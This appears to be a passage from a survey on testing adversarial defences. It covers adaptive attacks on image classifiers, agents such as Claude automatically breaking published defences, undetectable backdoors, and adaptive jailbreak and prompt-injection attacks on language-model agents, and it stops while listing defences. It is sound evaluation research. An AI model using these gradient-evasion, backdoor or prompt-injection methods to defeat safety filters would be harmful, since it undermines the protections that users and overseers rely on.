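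For some classifiers, the minimal test, AutoAttack, is nearly as good as a stronger one. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) tested nearly 50 defended classifiers, most of them adversarially trained. Its method learns good starting points for each classifier and stops attacking images that look too hard. It always beat AutoAttack, but only by 0.1 percentage points on average, and it used about a tenth as many steps. Because the method relies on gradients, its close agreement with AutoAttack does not rule out gradient masking that defeats both.

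### Restrictions and warnings on RobustBench

RobustBench gets more reliable figures partly by excluding defences on which AutoAttack is likely to fail (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020). A classifier must generally have non-zero gradients, always give the same answer to the same image, and not run an optimisation loop while classifying. These rules roughly correspond to the problems of shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding gradients. The organisers think defences that break the rules and offer no proof of robustness often hinder gradient attacks without adding much robustness. They accept that the restrictions may bias the leaderboard and plan to lift them if reliable standard tests for such defences appear.

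A classifier can satisfy all three rules and still get an inflated score. The defence on which FAB found nothing had a reported accuracy of 52.4%, and AutoAttack reduced it to 18.50%. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, accounted for more than 10 points of that reduction after the gradient attacks had run. This was suspicious because an attacker with access to gradients has more information and should do better. The organisers then ran Square Attack with 30 random starts instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.40%. AutoAttack now warns when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks, and RobustBench marks the entry as potentially unreliable.

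RobustBench also accepts results from adaptive attacks and lists the lowest accuracy that anyone has found for each classifier, partly to discourage developers from tuning their defences to AutoAttack. This works only if people run adaptive attacks and submit the results. An earlier project, RobustML, relied entirely on outside evaluations and did not receive enough of them. If a RobustBench entry has no adaptive result, the classifier may be robust, or nobody may have tried hard to break it.

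### Defences that change at test time

The rule against optimisation loops excludes many defences that adapt to each input. Some "purify" the image before classifying it, and others adjust the network itself. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) retested nine of these defences in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* and found that all nine were less robust than originally reported. The table shows five, all on CIFAR-10 at an l∞ budget of 8/255. "Network alone" means the same network without the test-time defence.

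| Defence | Reported | New test | Network alone | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable neural ODE | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Anti-adversary | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| AID-Purifier | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Score-based purification | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |
| Self-supervised purification | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |

Four of the nine made an already robust network less robust.

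In two cases, a default behaviour in AutoAttack helped to hide the problem. AutoAttack returns the original image when its attack fails or the network already misclassifies the image. The developers had run it on the network alone and then tested the full defence on the images it returned, most of which were unaltered. The neural ODE defence had 60.9% accuracy on images from AutoAttack, but 52.2% on images from Auto-PGD, which altered every input.

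The anti-adversary defence changes each image to raise the network's confidence in its chosen label. This preserves the label but disrupts attacks that rely on confidence scores, including Square Attack. Under an attack that used only labels, accuracy was 66.6% with or without the defence. A label-only attack similarly bypassed MemGuard. The original testers of score-based purification approximated a gradient they could have computed exactly. The most effective attack differed between defences, so replacing AutoAttack with another fixed set would not have solved the problem.

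The same difficulties returned with DiffPure, which purifies images using a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) questioned DiffPure's AutoAttack results because they relied on approximate gradients. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes AutoAttack's failure on such defences to vanishing or exploding gradients, memory cost and randomness. According to *ADBM* (2024), even the improved tests that followed were too weak, and one used too few steps or random samples. *DiffBreak* also faults testers for purifying each altered image only once, since an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly until one attempt succeeds. *TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% accuracy for two standard diffusion defences under an attack from *DiffBreak*, but that attack does not use the usual norm budgets, so the result does not refute claims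 of robustness within those budgets.

### What a fixed set is good for

Fixed sets remain useful because adaptive attacks have drawbacks too. They take a lot of expert time, and RobustBench points out that nobody can standardise them, since each one is made for a particular defence. One defence may therefore look worse than another only because a more skilful attacker tested it. New attack code can also contain mistakes, as the dispute over "ensemble everything everywhere" showed. AutoAttack takes much less effort, and anyone can repeat the test. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) credits RobustBench with making results in the field much more reproducible and comparable.

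A fixed set is also useful for catching regressions, changes that accidentally make a system worse. A developer can run the same attacks after every update. If robust accuracy falls from 60% to 45%, these attacks now succeed on more images. A rise is harder to interpret, because the update may have made the classifier more robust or only masked its gradients.

Low accuracy under a fixed set of attacks is strong evidence against a defence, but high accuracy shows only that those attacks, at those settings, did not reduce it further. For a classifier produced by ordinary adversarial training, the results of Liu and colleagues suggest that a stronger general-purpose attack would change the measured accuracy very little. There is no comparable evidence for new kinds of defence, and AutoAttack's estimate of accuracy on CIFAR-10 for one of them, "ensemble everything everywhere", was more than five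 times too high.

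## How is an attack adapted to a defence?

To build an adaptive attack, a tester works out why a defence seems to resist existing attacks, then designs one that overcomes the obstacle. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that hardly any developers tested their defences this way in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences and circumvented every one, although the developers had tested almost all of them with adaptive attacks. In most cases, the new attacks reduced accuracy to that of a comparable network without the defence.

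A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. The developers of twelve of the thirteen defences acknowledged that the new attacks worked, and the developers of the thirteenth did not reply. Tramèr and colleagues had chosen the thirteen to illustrate different ideas and published their results for all of them, so they did not report only their successes.

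### From the code to a working attack

They began each test by reading the defence's paper and source code for reasons it might still fail. They then turned the most promising reason into an attack by choosing a loss and a method of increasing it. If the attack failed, they used what they had learned to change the loss or the method and tried again.

One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs are kept, so the predictions shift abruptly and the gradients become useless. From this description, a tester can guess that the defence works by gradient masking and that adversarial examples still exist. The tester can then search for them without gradients. Tramèr and colleagues found that for some defences such a search works better than a gradient attack, even when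 the tester has full access to the network.

Their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the developers had used. They started with something close to plain gradient descent and added complications only when it failed, because simple attacks are easier to debug. If gradients could pass through the whole defence, they attacked all of it. If it had many parts, they looked for the one or two it depended on and targeted those.

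Many of the papers combined a new defence with adversarial training. As with thermometer encoding, several of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training often failed to find adversarial examples.

### Choosing the loss

A loss can be easy to raise and still lead the attack to the wrong images. Suppose a defence consists of a classifier and a detector that rejects suspicious images. The attack succeeds only if the classifier is wrong and the detector accepts the image. Let a be the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the correct one, so that a is positive when the classifier is wrong. Let b be the detector's threshold minus the suspicion score it gives the image, so that b is positive when the detector accepts it. Here are two altered copies of the same photograph:

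| Copy | a | b | a + b | Smaller of a and b | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | −2 | 7 | −2 | Detector rejects it |
| B | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | Attack succeeds |

An attack that maximises a + b will select copy A, which fails. The smaller of a and b is a better loss because it is positive exactly when the attack succeeds. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack. With an inconsistent loss, an attack may fail even if it reaches the highest possible loss, so more steps or computing time won't help. Five of their thirteen case studies illustrate this problem.

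The tester can also get past a detector by changing the attack's goal. To disguise a photograph of a dog, the tester picks an unaltered photograph of a cat and records the values it produces in one of the network's inner layers. The attack then changes the dog photograph, within the budget, until it produces nearly the same values in that layer. Any later part of the defence that relies on those values, including a detector, will treat the altered photograph much like an ordinary photograph of a cat. Tramèr and colleagues found this effective against many defences that try to detect adversarial examples.

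### Three tools for difficult gradients

A network computes its answer in a forward pass through its layers, and a program then works backwards through the layers to compute the gradient. The gradient is a product of one factor per layer, so a single component with a derivative of zero makes the gradient zero.

Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) estimates gradients through a defence component that has no useful derivative. It uses the real component in the forward pass but replaces its derivative in the backward pass with that of a similar, smoother function. Suppose a defence rounds every brightness value to the nearest 0.1. It turns 0.64 into 0.6, and since a slightly different value would also become 0.6, the derivative is zero. If the loss rises by 5 for each unit of the rounded value, the true gradient is 5 × 0 = 0. The simplest replacement is a function that returns its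 input unchanged, whose derivative is 1. The estimated gradient is then 5 × 1 = 5, so the attack raises the brightness. Once the brightness passes 0.65, the rounded value jumps to 0.7, so a change of little more than 0.01 in the image changes the classifier's input by 0.1. The same replacement often works for components that remove noise from an image, because their output closely resembles their input.

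Random defences need a different tool, called expectation over transformation (EOT). The attack computes the gradient under n separate random draws, g₁ to gₙ, and follows the average:

g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) ÷ n

If four draws give gradients of 3, −1, 2 and −2 for one pixel, the average is 0.5. An attack that used only one of these draws would have an even chance of moving the pixel the wrong way. The random error in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so using 100 draws instead of one reduces the error to a tenth but takes 100 times as much computation.

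The tester can also remove a component that hinders the attack, attack the simplified model, and try the resulting images on the full defence. This is a transfer attack, like those used against targets an attacker has never queried, except that the tester builds the substitute from the target itself. The images are evidence against the defence only if they also fool the original model.

### "Ensemble everything everywhere", step by step

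These tools were enough to break most of the defence in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024). The defence is based on the observation that an attack on a network does not fully fool its intermediate layers. If someone alters a photograph of a dog so that the network labels it "car", the earlier layers still represent it mostly as a dog. The defence therefore uses predictions from many layers. It also makes copies of the image that are 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side, and enlarges them all to full size. The copies are also shifted slightly at random.

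A rule called CrossMax combines the predictions so that no single layer can dominate. Suppose three layers give these scores, and an attacker has fooled only layer C:

| Layer | Dog | Car | Dog, adjusted | Car, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 0 | −2 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| C | 2 | 20 | −18 | 0 |

A plain average gives 3.7 for "dog" and 8 for "car", so one fooled layer is enough to make the answer "car". CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, which gives the adjusted columns. It then subtracts the highest value in each column, which changes nothing here because that value is already 0. Finally, it takes a middle value for each label, such as the second highest of the three. That gives 0 for "dog" and −2 for "car", so the answer is "dog".

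The same rule also hinders gradient attacks. If the attacker raises layer C's score for "car" from 20 to 30, the final scores don't change, so the gradient doesn't reflect progress in that layer. The layer that supplies the middling value can also change during the attack. Fort and Lakshminarayanan intended this, and describe it as a cat-and-mouse game for the attacker. They reported accuracy under AutoAttack of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training.

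Zhang and colleagues trained a smaller version with the public code, because the models behind the best published figures were not public. They looked for weaknesses by plotting how the loss varied around an image, and found a surface full of spikes. It became much smoother when they fixed the random choices, which suggested that randomness was hiding useful gradients. (The developers' original attack had also found only 60% of the adversarial examples in a test where every image was known to have one.) They then changed the attack in stages:

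| Attack on CIFAR-10, l∞ budget 8/255 | What changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | Standard set of attacks | 61.8% |
| PGD | 500 steps of a plain gradient attack | 54.0% |
| + transfer | Attack a copy with a plain average instead of CrossMax | 32.6% |
| + EOT | Average the gradient over random draws | 27.5% |
| + further adjustments | More steps, up to 100 draws, a different loss | 11.3% |

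Each figure is the mean of ten runs on 100 test images, so one percentage point corresponds to one image. Clean accuracy was 88.9%.

The plain gradient attack probably beat AutoAttack because its many steps partly averaged out the noise. Next, Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a plain average, and the model became easy to attack. This could have meant either that CrossMax provided all the robustness or that it was only masking the gradients. To find out which, they tried the images that fooled the simplified model on the full defence. Accuracy dropped by more than 20 points, although most of these images should have failed if CrossMax had provided real protection.

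Averaging over random draws lowered accuracy by about five points. The last stage used more computation and a loss that compares the correct label's score with the highest wrong one. It lowered accuracy by another 16 points without any new idea about the defence. These gains depend on the order of the changes, so they do not measure how much each technique would achieve alone. Averaging might have contributed more if it had come before the transfer step.

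A separate team was testing the defence at the same time and later joined the project. Their attack combined Auto-PGD, the self-adjusting gradient attack from AutoAttack, with the transfer trick and 100 random draws, and reduced accuracy to 16.4%. They then started the search with three times the permitted budget and shrank it to the permitted size before the end, which is legitimate because only the final image has to stay within the budget. This reduced accuracy to 15.3%, and using 1,000 steps brought it down to 13.8%. Combining both teams' best attacks image by image gave the final figure of 10.9%. The close agreement between the teams is reassuring about the code but is weaker evidence about the true robustness, since both attacks follow gradients through the same simplified model.

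The defence had seemed more credible than most because attacks on it produced changes that people could interpret. An attack aimed at the label "cat" produced something that looked like a cat. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had proposed that a model with this property would also be robust. Zhang and colleagues agree that many robust models have it, but their results show that a model can have it and still be easy to attack. ME-Net, an earlier defence and one of the thirteen that Tramèr and colleagues examined, had already failed in the same way.

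### The bug in the first version

The first version of the attack exceeded its budget because of a coding mistake. It ran in up to 20 rounds, each starting from the image that the previous round had produced. The code correctly limited the change in each round to 8/255, but it measured the change from the start of the round instead of from the original photograph. After n rounds the total could therefore reach

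n × 8/255

or 160/255 after 20 rounds, which is well over half the full range from black to white.

Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's two developers, found the mistake in December 2024 when he tried to reproduce the attack with his own code and got different results. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, he reports maximum changes of about 15.8/255 after two rounds, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. These figures match the formula almost exactly. Zhang and colleagues promptly acknowledged the error and replaced the results in 2025.

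Even after the correction, most of the defence's apparent robustness was gone. Fort's own figure of over 20% on CIFAR-100 is consistent with the corrected 13.6%, because he tested a stronger version of the defence that combined predictions from all 54 layers of its network.

Zhang and colleagues now separate the attack from the scoring. One script runs the attack and saves the altered images to disk. A second script, which shares no steps with the attack, loads them and tests them against the original defence and the original data. If the second script measures each change from the original photograph, it will catch a budget error of this kind however many rounds the attack has. The attack can still use simplified models and stand-in gradients to search for an adversarial example, but they don't affect the scoring. If the defence is random, the saved image has to fool the classifier under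 new random draws, so an attack gets no credit for one lucky draw during the search.

A developer who doubts a reported break can also check the saved images without understanding or rerunning the attack code.

### How far can agents do the work?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy worked on all thirteen defences they studied. Language models that write and run code have since made that conclusion less certain. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these models could break published image defences without human help.

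A search of about 612,000 research papers yielded 211 distinct defences with public code. Most of the code still would not run even after a few hours of work. The final set has 51 implementations from 46 papers, plus 24 from a course on evaluating robustness, whose instructors had rewritten known defences to be short and easy to analyse.

An agent receives the paper, the code, a working version of the classifier, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images. It must return altered images that stay within the budget. A program can check the result by measuring the classifier's accuracy on those images. In the benchmark, an attack succeeds if it reduces accuracy to less than half of clean accuracy, so a classifier with 90% clean accuracy must fall below 45%. Carlini and colleagues caution that a success does not prove that the published defence is broken, since they may have simplified it or chosen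 poor settings.

General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. Agents did better when the researchers divided the work into four tasks: getting the classifier running, making it possible to compute gradients, checking that a single gradient step worked as an attack, and extending that step into a full attack. The best model on real code in the March 2025 version was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Of the 51 real implementations, it got 31 running, computed gradients for 22, carried out a single-step attack on 13 and succeeded with a full attack on 11.

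Some of the failures had little to do with security. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the library TensorFlow, mostly because the models kept calling functions that version lacked. Other failures occurred in adapting the attack to the defence. In one case, the agent replaced a component that had no gradient with a stand-in whose gradient was meaningless, so the attack had no useful direction to follow. When a full attack failed because of obfuscated gradients, the agent never found the right fix. Even giving the models a published paper that described how to break the defence did not help much.

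Results improved within a few months. In the version published that July, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported these success rates:

| Agent | Course exercises | Real implementations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The two Claude models were almost equal on the exercises, but the newer one broke more than twice as many real defences. Testing the agents only on the exercises would have missed most of that progress. The exercises are also a poor guide to how often an agent will succeed on ordinary research code.

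These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores probably understate what agents could do by the end of 2026. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that devised new attack algorithms, mostly by recombining and tuning parts of existing ones. These algorithms outperformed more than 30 earlier methods on language models.

Agents are already cheap enough to use on every new defence. In the March 2025 tests, an attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. If the agent finds adversarial examples and a separate script confirms them, it has exposed a weakness, even if nobody understands how the attack works. If it finds none, a person still has to read its code and logs, because an outdated library may have stopped the agent before it could attack the defence.

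## How can a strong defence be told from a weak attack?

A strong defence and a weak attack can produce the same measured robust accuracy. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) tested two classifiers that each kept 48% accuracy under PGD, the standard gradient attack. One was adversarially trained, and the attack on it had taken 100 steps. The other combined several deliberately varied networks, and its developers had used only 10 steps to attack it; its accuracy fell to 0% when the attack took 100 steps.

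Testers can look for errors in an attack by running it on cases where they already know roughly what should happen. If the result is wrong there, the attack's failure against the defence is poor evidence that the defence is robust.

### Checks with a known outcome

In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues list checks that would have exposed errors in published evaluations. One is whether the attack ran for enough steps. A gradient attack adjusts an image until no small change would increase the classifier's error, so its success rate should level off as steps are added. The simplest test is to double the number of steps. If more attacks succeed, the original attack had not finished and the reported accuracy is too high. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, attacks with full access to the model usually level off within 100 or 1,000 steps, but some published cases needed a million.

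Accuracy should also never rise as the attack's budget grows, because a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does. At an l∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into the same plain grey square, because no brightness value is more than 0.5 from the middle of the scale. An ordinary classifier gives that square a single label, so with ten equally common classes its robust accuracy cannot exceed 10%. With no limit, the attacker can substitute a picture of something else, so accuracy should be zero. Accuracy above either of these levels means that the attack is missing adversarial examples that exist.

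*Busting the Paper Ballot* reports both warning signs in undefended networks that read marks on ballots. Some networks kept part of their accuracy under an unlimited attack budget, and the accuracy of one did not fall steadily as the budget grew. The cause was rounding, which reduced gradients to zero. In one network, the gradient was zero at the first step for all 1,000 ballot marks and blanks tested.

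Malware is a less clear case. The altered program still has to do its damage, so even unlimited changes may not guarantee success. *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) describes a detector that had kept over 83.45% accuracy against 15 gradient attacks with no limit on the changes. Those attacks were too weak, since a new attack designed for the detector's yes-or-no input features succeeded 94.56% of the time.

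White-box attacks should also lower accuracy more than black-box ones, because they can use more information. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, compared white-box PGD with a black-box version that estimates the gradient from the classifier's scores. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier behaved as expected, with 42% accuracy under white-box PGD and 53% under the black-box version. An ordinary classifier with a small image-processing network in front of it kept 88% accuracy under white-box PGD but only 5% under the black-box version. An attack that ignored the added network when computing gradients reduced its accuracy to 0%. Lower accuracy under a black-box attack than under a white-box one is strong evidence of gradient masking.

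Carlini and colleagues recommend making this comparison image by image, because an average can hide the images that need investigating, those on which only the black-box attack works. They also recommend an attack that uses only the model's predicted labels, since a defence can distort the model's scores.

Gradient attacks should also beat random search. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying a few hundred thousand random changes to each of about a hundred images. If random search finds an adversarial example that the gradient attack missed, the gradient attack needs improving. If it finds none, that is little evidence that the gradient attack is strong, because random search is a very weak attack on an image with thousands of values.

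To find the cause of a failed check, a tester can switch off parts of the defence. The attack should succeed against a similar network without the defence, and a randomised defence should become easier to attack once the tester holds its random choices constant. If the attack still fails, it is probably faulty.

### Planting an adversarial example

None of these checks tests directly whether an attack can find an adversarial example within the budget that the defence claims to withstand. The Attack Optimality Index doesn't either, since it compares attacks only with one another. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, solve this problem by modifying the classifier so that an adversarial example certainly exists. Their binarization test works as follows for each image:

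1. The tester makes many randomly altered copies of the image, usually 999, that stay slightly inside the budget. The tester also makes one copy that uses the whole budget, with every brightness value moved up or down by ε.
2. The tester passes the image and all the copies through the network and records the values that reach the last layer.
3. The tester replaces the last layer with a new one that has only two labels. Training teaches it to give label 0 to the original and the 999 copies, and label 1 to the full-budget copy. If it cannot separate them perfectly, the tester skips the image.
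4. The tester runs the original attack on the modified network, starting from the unaltered image. The attack succeeds if it finds any change within the budget that produces label 1.

The full-budget copy guarantees that at least one such change exists. The earlier layers stay the same, so if they mask gradients in the original network, they also do so in the modified one. The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 95%.

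The test is only informative if it is hard enough. To measure its difficulty, the tester also tries random changes to the image, about as many as the attack makes queries. If random changes succeed almost as often as the attack, passing the test doesn't show that the attack is strong. Testers can make the test harder by training the new layer to give label 1 only to images very close to the planted copy. Zimmermann and colleagues advise starting with a very hard test and easing it until the attack nearly always succeeds, then checking that random changes still do much worse. Without this check, a tester could ease the test until almost any attack passed.

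One defence kept 32.32% accuracy under PGD, 8.16% under Auto-PGD and 0.71% under FAB. As the test became harder, PGD and Auto-PGD found the planted examples less often, while FAB still found them every time.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen peer-reviewed defences, and eleven of the evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences. For one of the remaining two, the original attack found the planted example only 4% of the time. The low score led them to a mistake in the code, which let some of the network's layers change their behaviour during the attack. They fixed it and increased the number of attack steps from 20 to 75. The test score rose to 100%, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from the reported 60.15% to at most 1%.

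All thirteen original evaluations were flawed, so eleven out of thirteen measures how often the test detects a flawed evaluation, not how common flawed evaluations are. Zhang and colleagues later used the same test on the evaluation of "ensemble everything everywhere" and found that it was also flawed, because the developers' own attack on the defence succeeded only 60% of the time.

The two flawed evaluations that passed the test did so for different reasons. In one, the attack moved images away from the label the classifier had predicted, rather than away from the correct label, so it corrected the classifier's mistake on some misclassified images. The modified network makes no mistakes on unaltered images, so the test could not reveal this error. For the other defence, random changes succeeded more than 75% of the time, and Zimmermann and colleagues could not make the test harder.

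Four of the improved attacks that broke these defences also failed the test. Those breaks are still valid, because a low test score only undermines a claim that the defence is robust.

Defences with a detector need two versions of the test. The regular version plants an example that the detector accepts. An attack that ignores the detector might still pass this version, because the detector may rarely reject anything in the modified task. The inverted version therefore plants an example that the detector rejects, and the attack has to find a rejected image. The original attack on one such defence scored 26% on the regular test and 63% on the inverted one. An attack aimed at both the classifier and the detector scored 99%, and reduced the defence's accuracy from a reported 99% to below 12%.

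### Six indicators of a failed attack

Pintor and colleagues examine the record of an attack's search to find out why the attack failed. They use six indicators, each of which corresponds to a known type of failure and suggests a way to fix it.

| Indicator | Sign of trouble | Suggested repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the program cannot compute it | Use a stand-in gradient (BPDA) |
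| Unstable predictions | Tiny random changes to the image alter the loss by an average of 10% or more | Average over random draws (EOT) |
| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later image that fails | Return the best image found |
| Incomplete optimisation | The loss was still improving at the end | Use more steps or a different step size |
| Transfer failure | The image fools the substitute model but not the full defence | Attack the full defence, or a closer substitute |
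| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with an unlimited budget | Change the loss |

Silent success was a common programming error. Pintor and colleagues found it in the versions of PGD in four widely used attack libraries.

The indicator for incomplete optimisation turns the advice about doubling the steps into a number. Pintor and colleagues define the loss so that the attack tries to lower it, and track the lowest value reached so far. For each image they compute

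D = (fall in the lowest loss over the last 10 steps) ÷ (fall over the whole attack)

and the indicator triggers if D is at least 1%. Suppose the loss starts at 4.0, and the lowest value is 1.2 after 40 steps and 0.8 after 50. Then D is 0.4 ÷ 3.2, or 12.5%, so the attack stopped too early. If the tester continues to 200 steps and the lowest value falls only from −1.99 to −2.00 over the last ten, D is 0.01 ÷ 6, or about 0.2%, and the indicator no longer triggers.

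The last ten steps of a ten-step attack are the whole attack, so D is 100% whenever the loss has fallen at all. As expected, the indicator triggered on every image for the defence whose accuracy later dropped from 48% to 0%. None of the six indicators triggered for the adversarially trained classifier, which also had 48% accuracy.

A low D can also mean that the attack never got started. One example is the original attack on defensive distillation, an older defence that makes classifiers extremely confident. The attack left accuracy at 95% without triggering this indicator, but it did trigger the indicators for unavailable gradients and unconstrained failure. A repaired attack reduced accuracy to 1%.

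The original attacks on seven defences left accuracy between 32% and 95%, and each triggered at least one indicator. The repaired attacks reduced accuracy to between 0% and 9%. Pintor and colleagues mostly chose defences whose original evaluations they knew to be wrong, so these results show that the indicators can diagnose known errors, but are weaker evidence that they can diagnose unfamiliar ones. The repairs are only partly automatic, because someone who understands the defence must still change the loss or build a better substitute.

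### False alarms and missed failures

An alarm does not always mean that the measured accuracy is badly wrong, because an attack can get stuck when very large changes are allowed and still work well when changes are limited to 8/255. Pintor and colleagues attacked six published robust classifiers with Auto-PGD, and for each one the unlimited-budget indicator triggered on at least two of the ten images tested. They concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. But most of these classifiers use adversarial training, and Liu and colleagues found that a stronger general-purpose attack hardly lowered the accuracy of such classifiers.

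The unlimited-budget check can also give false reassurance. Zhang and colleagues point out that "Ensemble everything everywhere" seemed to pass it because attacks with no limit produced recognisable pictures.

Boytsov and colleagues built a defence for which the comparison between white-box and black-box attacks largely fails. They again placed a small network in front of a classifier, this time a lightly adversarially trained one. They made three such models, and the defence picks one at random for each query. The table gives accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255.

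| Defence | No attack | AutoAttack's gradient attacks | Square Attack added | Attack that bypasses the added network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 95.2% | 92.4% | 41.0% | 15.2% |
| Random choice of three | 94.4% | 92.4% | 90.8% | 18.2% |

With one model, the black-box Square Attack makes the gradient masking obvious. With three models, each query may go to a different one, so it is hard to determine whether the attack's last change helped. Accuracy still drops by 1.6 points, which is more than the 0.2 points that trigger an AutoAttack warning, but a drop of this size gives no indication that the true accuracy is below 20%.

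Carlini and colleagues call their own list "neither necessary nor sufficient" and expect some useless defences to satisfy every item. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) argues that most tests for gradient masking give only a yes-or-no answer, and proposes measures of its extent. Pintor and colleagues compare their indicators to software tests, which can reveal known kinds of bug but cannot show that a program has no bugs.

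Testing also has a theoretical limit when a classifier comes from a dishonest supplier. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed how a supplier could add a hidden mechanism that responds only to a valid digital signature concealed in tiny details of the input. Anyone with the secret key can alter any input slightly to get the answer they want. For a tester who can only query the classifier, finding such an input is as hard as forging a signature, so no practical query-based test would reveal the mechanism.

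A tester with full access might notice the signature check, so Goldwasser and colleagues also designed backdoors that no efficient test can detect even with full access. This guarantee relies on standard cryptographic assumptions and covers only simple networks with one hidden layer. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of guarantee to standard pretrained image classifiers, under a similar assumption.

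An ordinary attack can sometimes succeed against a classifier even when its backdoor cannot be detected. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, note that in one of the 2022 designs, an attacker without the key can find stronger adversarial examples than the key holder can, so a good ordinary attack would still show that the classifier is vulnerable. Their own design gives the key holder an advantage over other attackers and stays hidden even from a tester with unlimited computing power. However, it concerns a different kind of adversarial example, in which a large change to the input leaves the output almost the same.

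## How do defences of language models fare against adaptive attackers?

Adaptive attackers have defeated most of the jailbreak and prompt injection defences tested against them, including many that had stopped nearly every attack in earlier tests. A few defences did better in tests in 2026, but each of those tests left out attacks that might have worked.

### Why text is hard to search

Text cannot change by tiny amounts, as the brightness values of an image can. An attacker has to replace whole tokens, and a small change in wording can alter the model's behaviour abruptly. The best-known gradient attack on text, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses gradients to guess which replacements might help and then tries them. With its original settings, it takes 500 steps of 512 trials each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise 20 tokens. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on language models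 unreliable and generally recommend methods that work on the text directly.

Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, compared GCG with Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP). In TAP, one language model writes candidate attacks, another scores the target's responses, and the search continues from promising candidates. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, GCG succeeded 24.1% of the time and TAP 45.2%, although GCG had full access to the model and TAP could only query it. For an image classifier, a query-only attack beating a full-access one would be strong evidence of gradient masking. It is much weaker evidence for text, since it happened here with a model that had no added defence.

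TAP is not dependable either. More capable models wrote better attacks, but models with safety training sometimes refused to write any. TAP succeeded only about 5% of the time against GPT-5, and attacks developed on small open models did not transfer to it.

Some automated attacks fail because the search gets no feedback it can use to improve. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a training method against prompt injection, describes an automated attack whose score stayed at zero for most combinations of model and defence, which left the search with no way to rank its attempts. The developers did not report this as a robustness result, and limited their claims to static attacks.

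A successful attack is also harder to recognise on a language model than on a classifier. A classifier's label is either right or wrong, but deciding whether a text is harmful takes judgement, and the usual judge is another language model, which can make mistakes. In one of Nasr and colleagues' tests, an automated attacker learned to get high scores by repetition alone, without showing that the defence had failed. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked their successful attacks by hand.

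### AgentDojo

For agents, which are language models that act through tools, a program can often check directly whether an attack succeeded. AgentDojo, a widely used test bed, simulates an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and a team chat. Each test pairs a user's task, such as summarising unread e-mails, with an attacker's goal, such as sending calendar entries to an outsider. Hofer and colleagues count more than 900 such pairs. The attacker controls text where untrusted material would naturally appear, such as the body of an e-mail. After the agent finishes, a program inspects the simulated environment to see, for example, whether the agent sent the calendar entries.

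AgentDojo's own attacks are static, but other researchers can add adaptive ones while keeping its tasks and automatic checks. Most published success rates for prompt injection still come from fixed sets of attacks like these, according to *AutoPI* (2026). *AutoPI* instead reports how success varies with the number of attempts.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

Nasr and colleagues did this in October 2025, in a study that covered twelve defences of four kinds:

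- Prompting defences (Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO) add text to the model's input, for example by repeating the user's request after the untrusted material.
- Training defences (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) train the model on examples of attacks.
- Filters (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor) use a separate detector to flag suspicious text.
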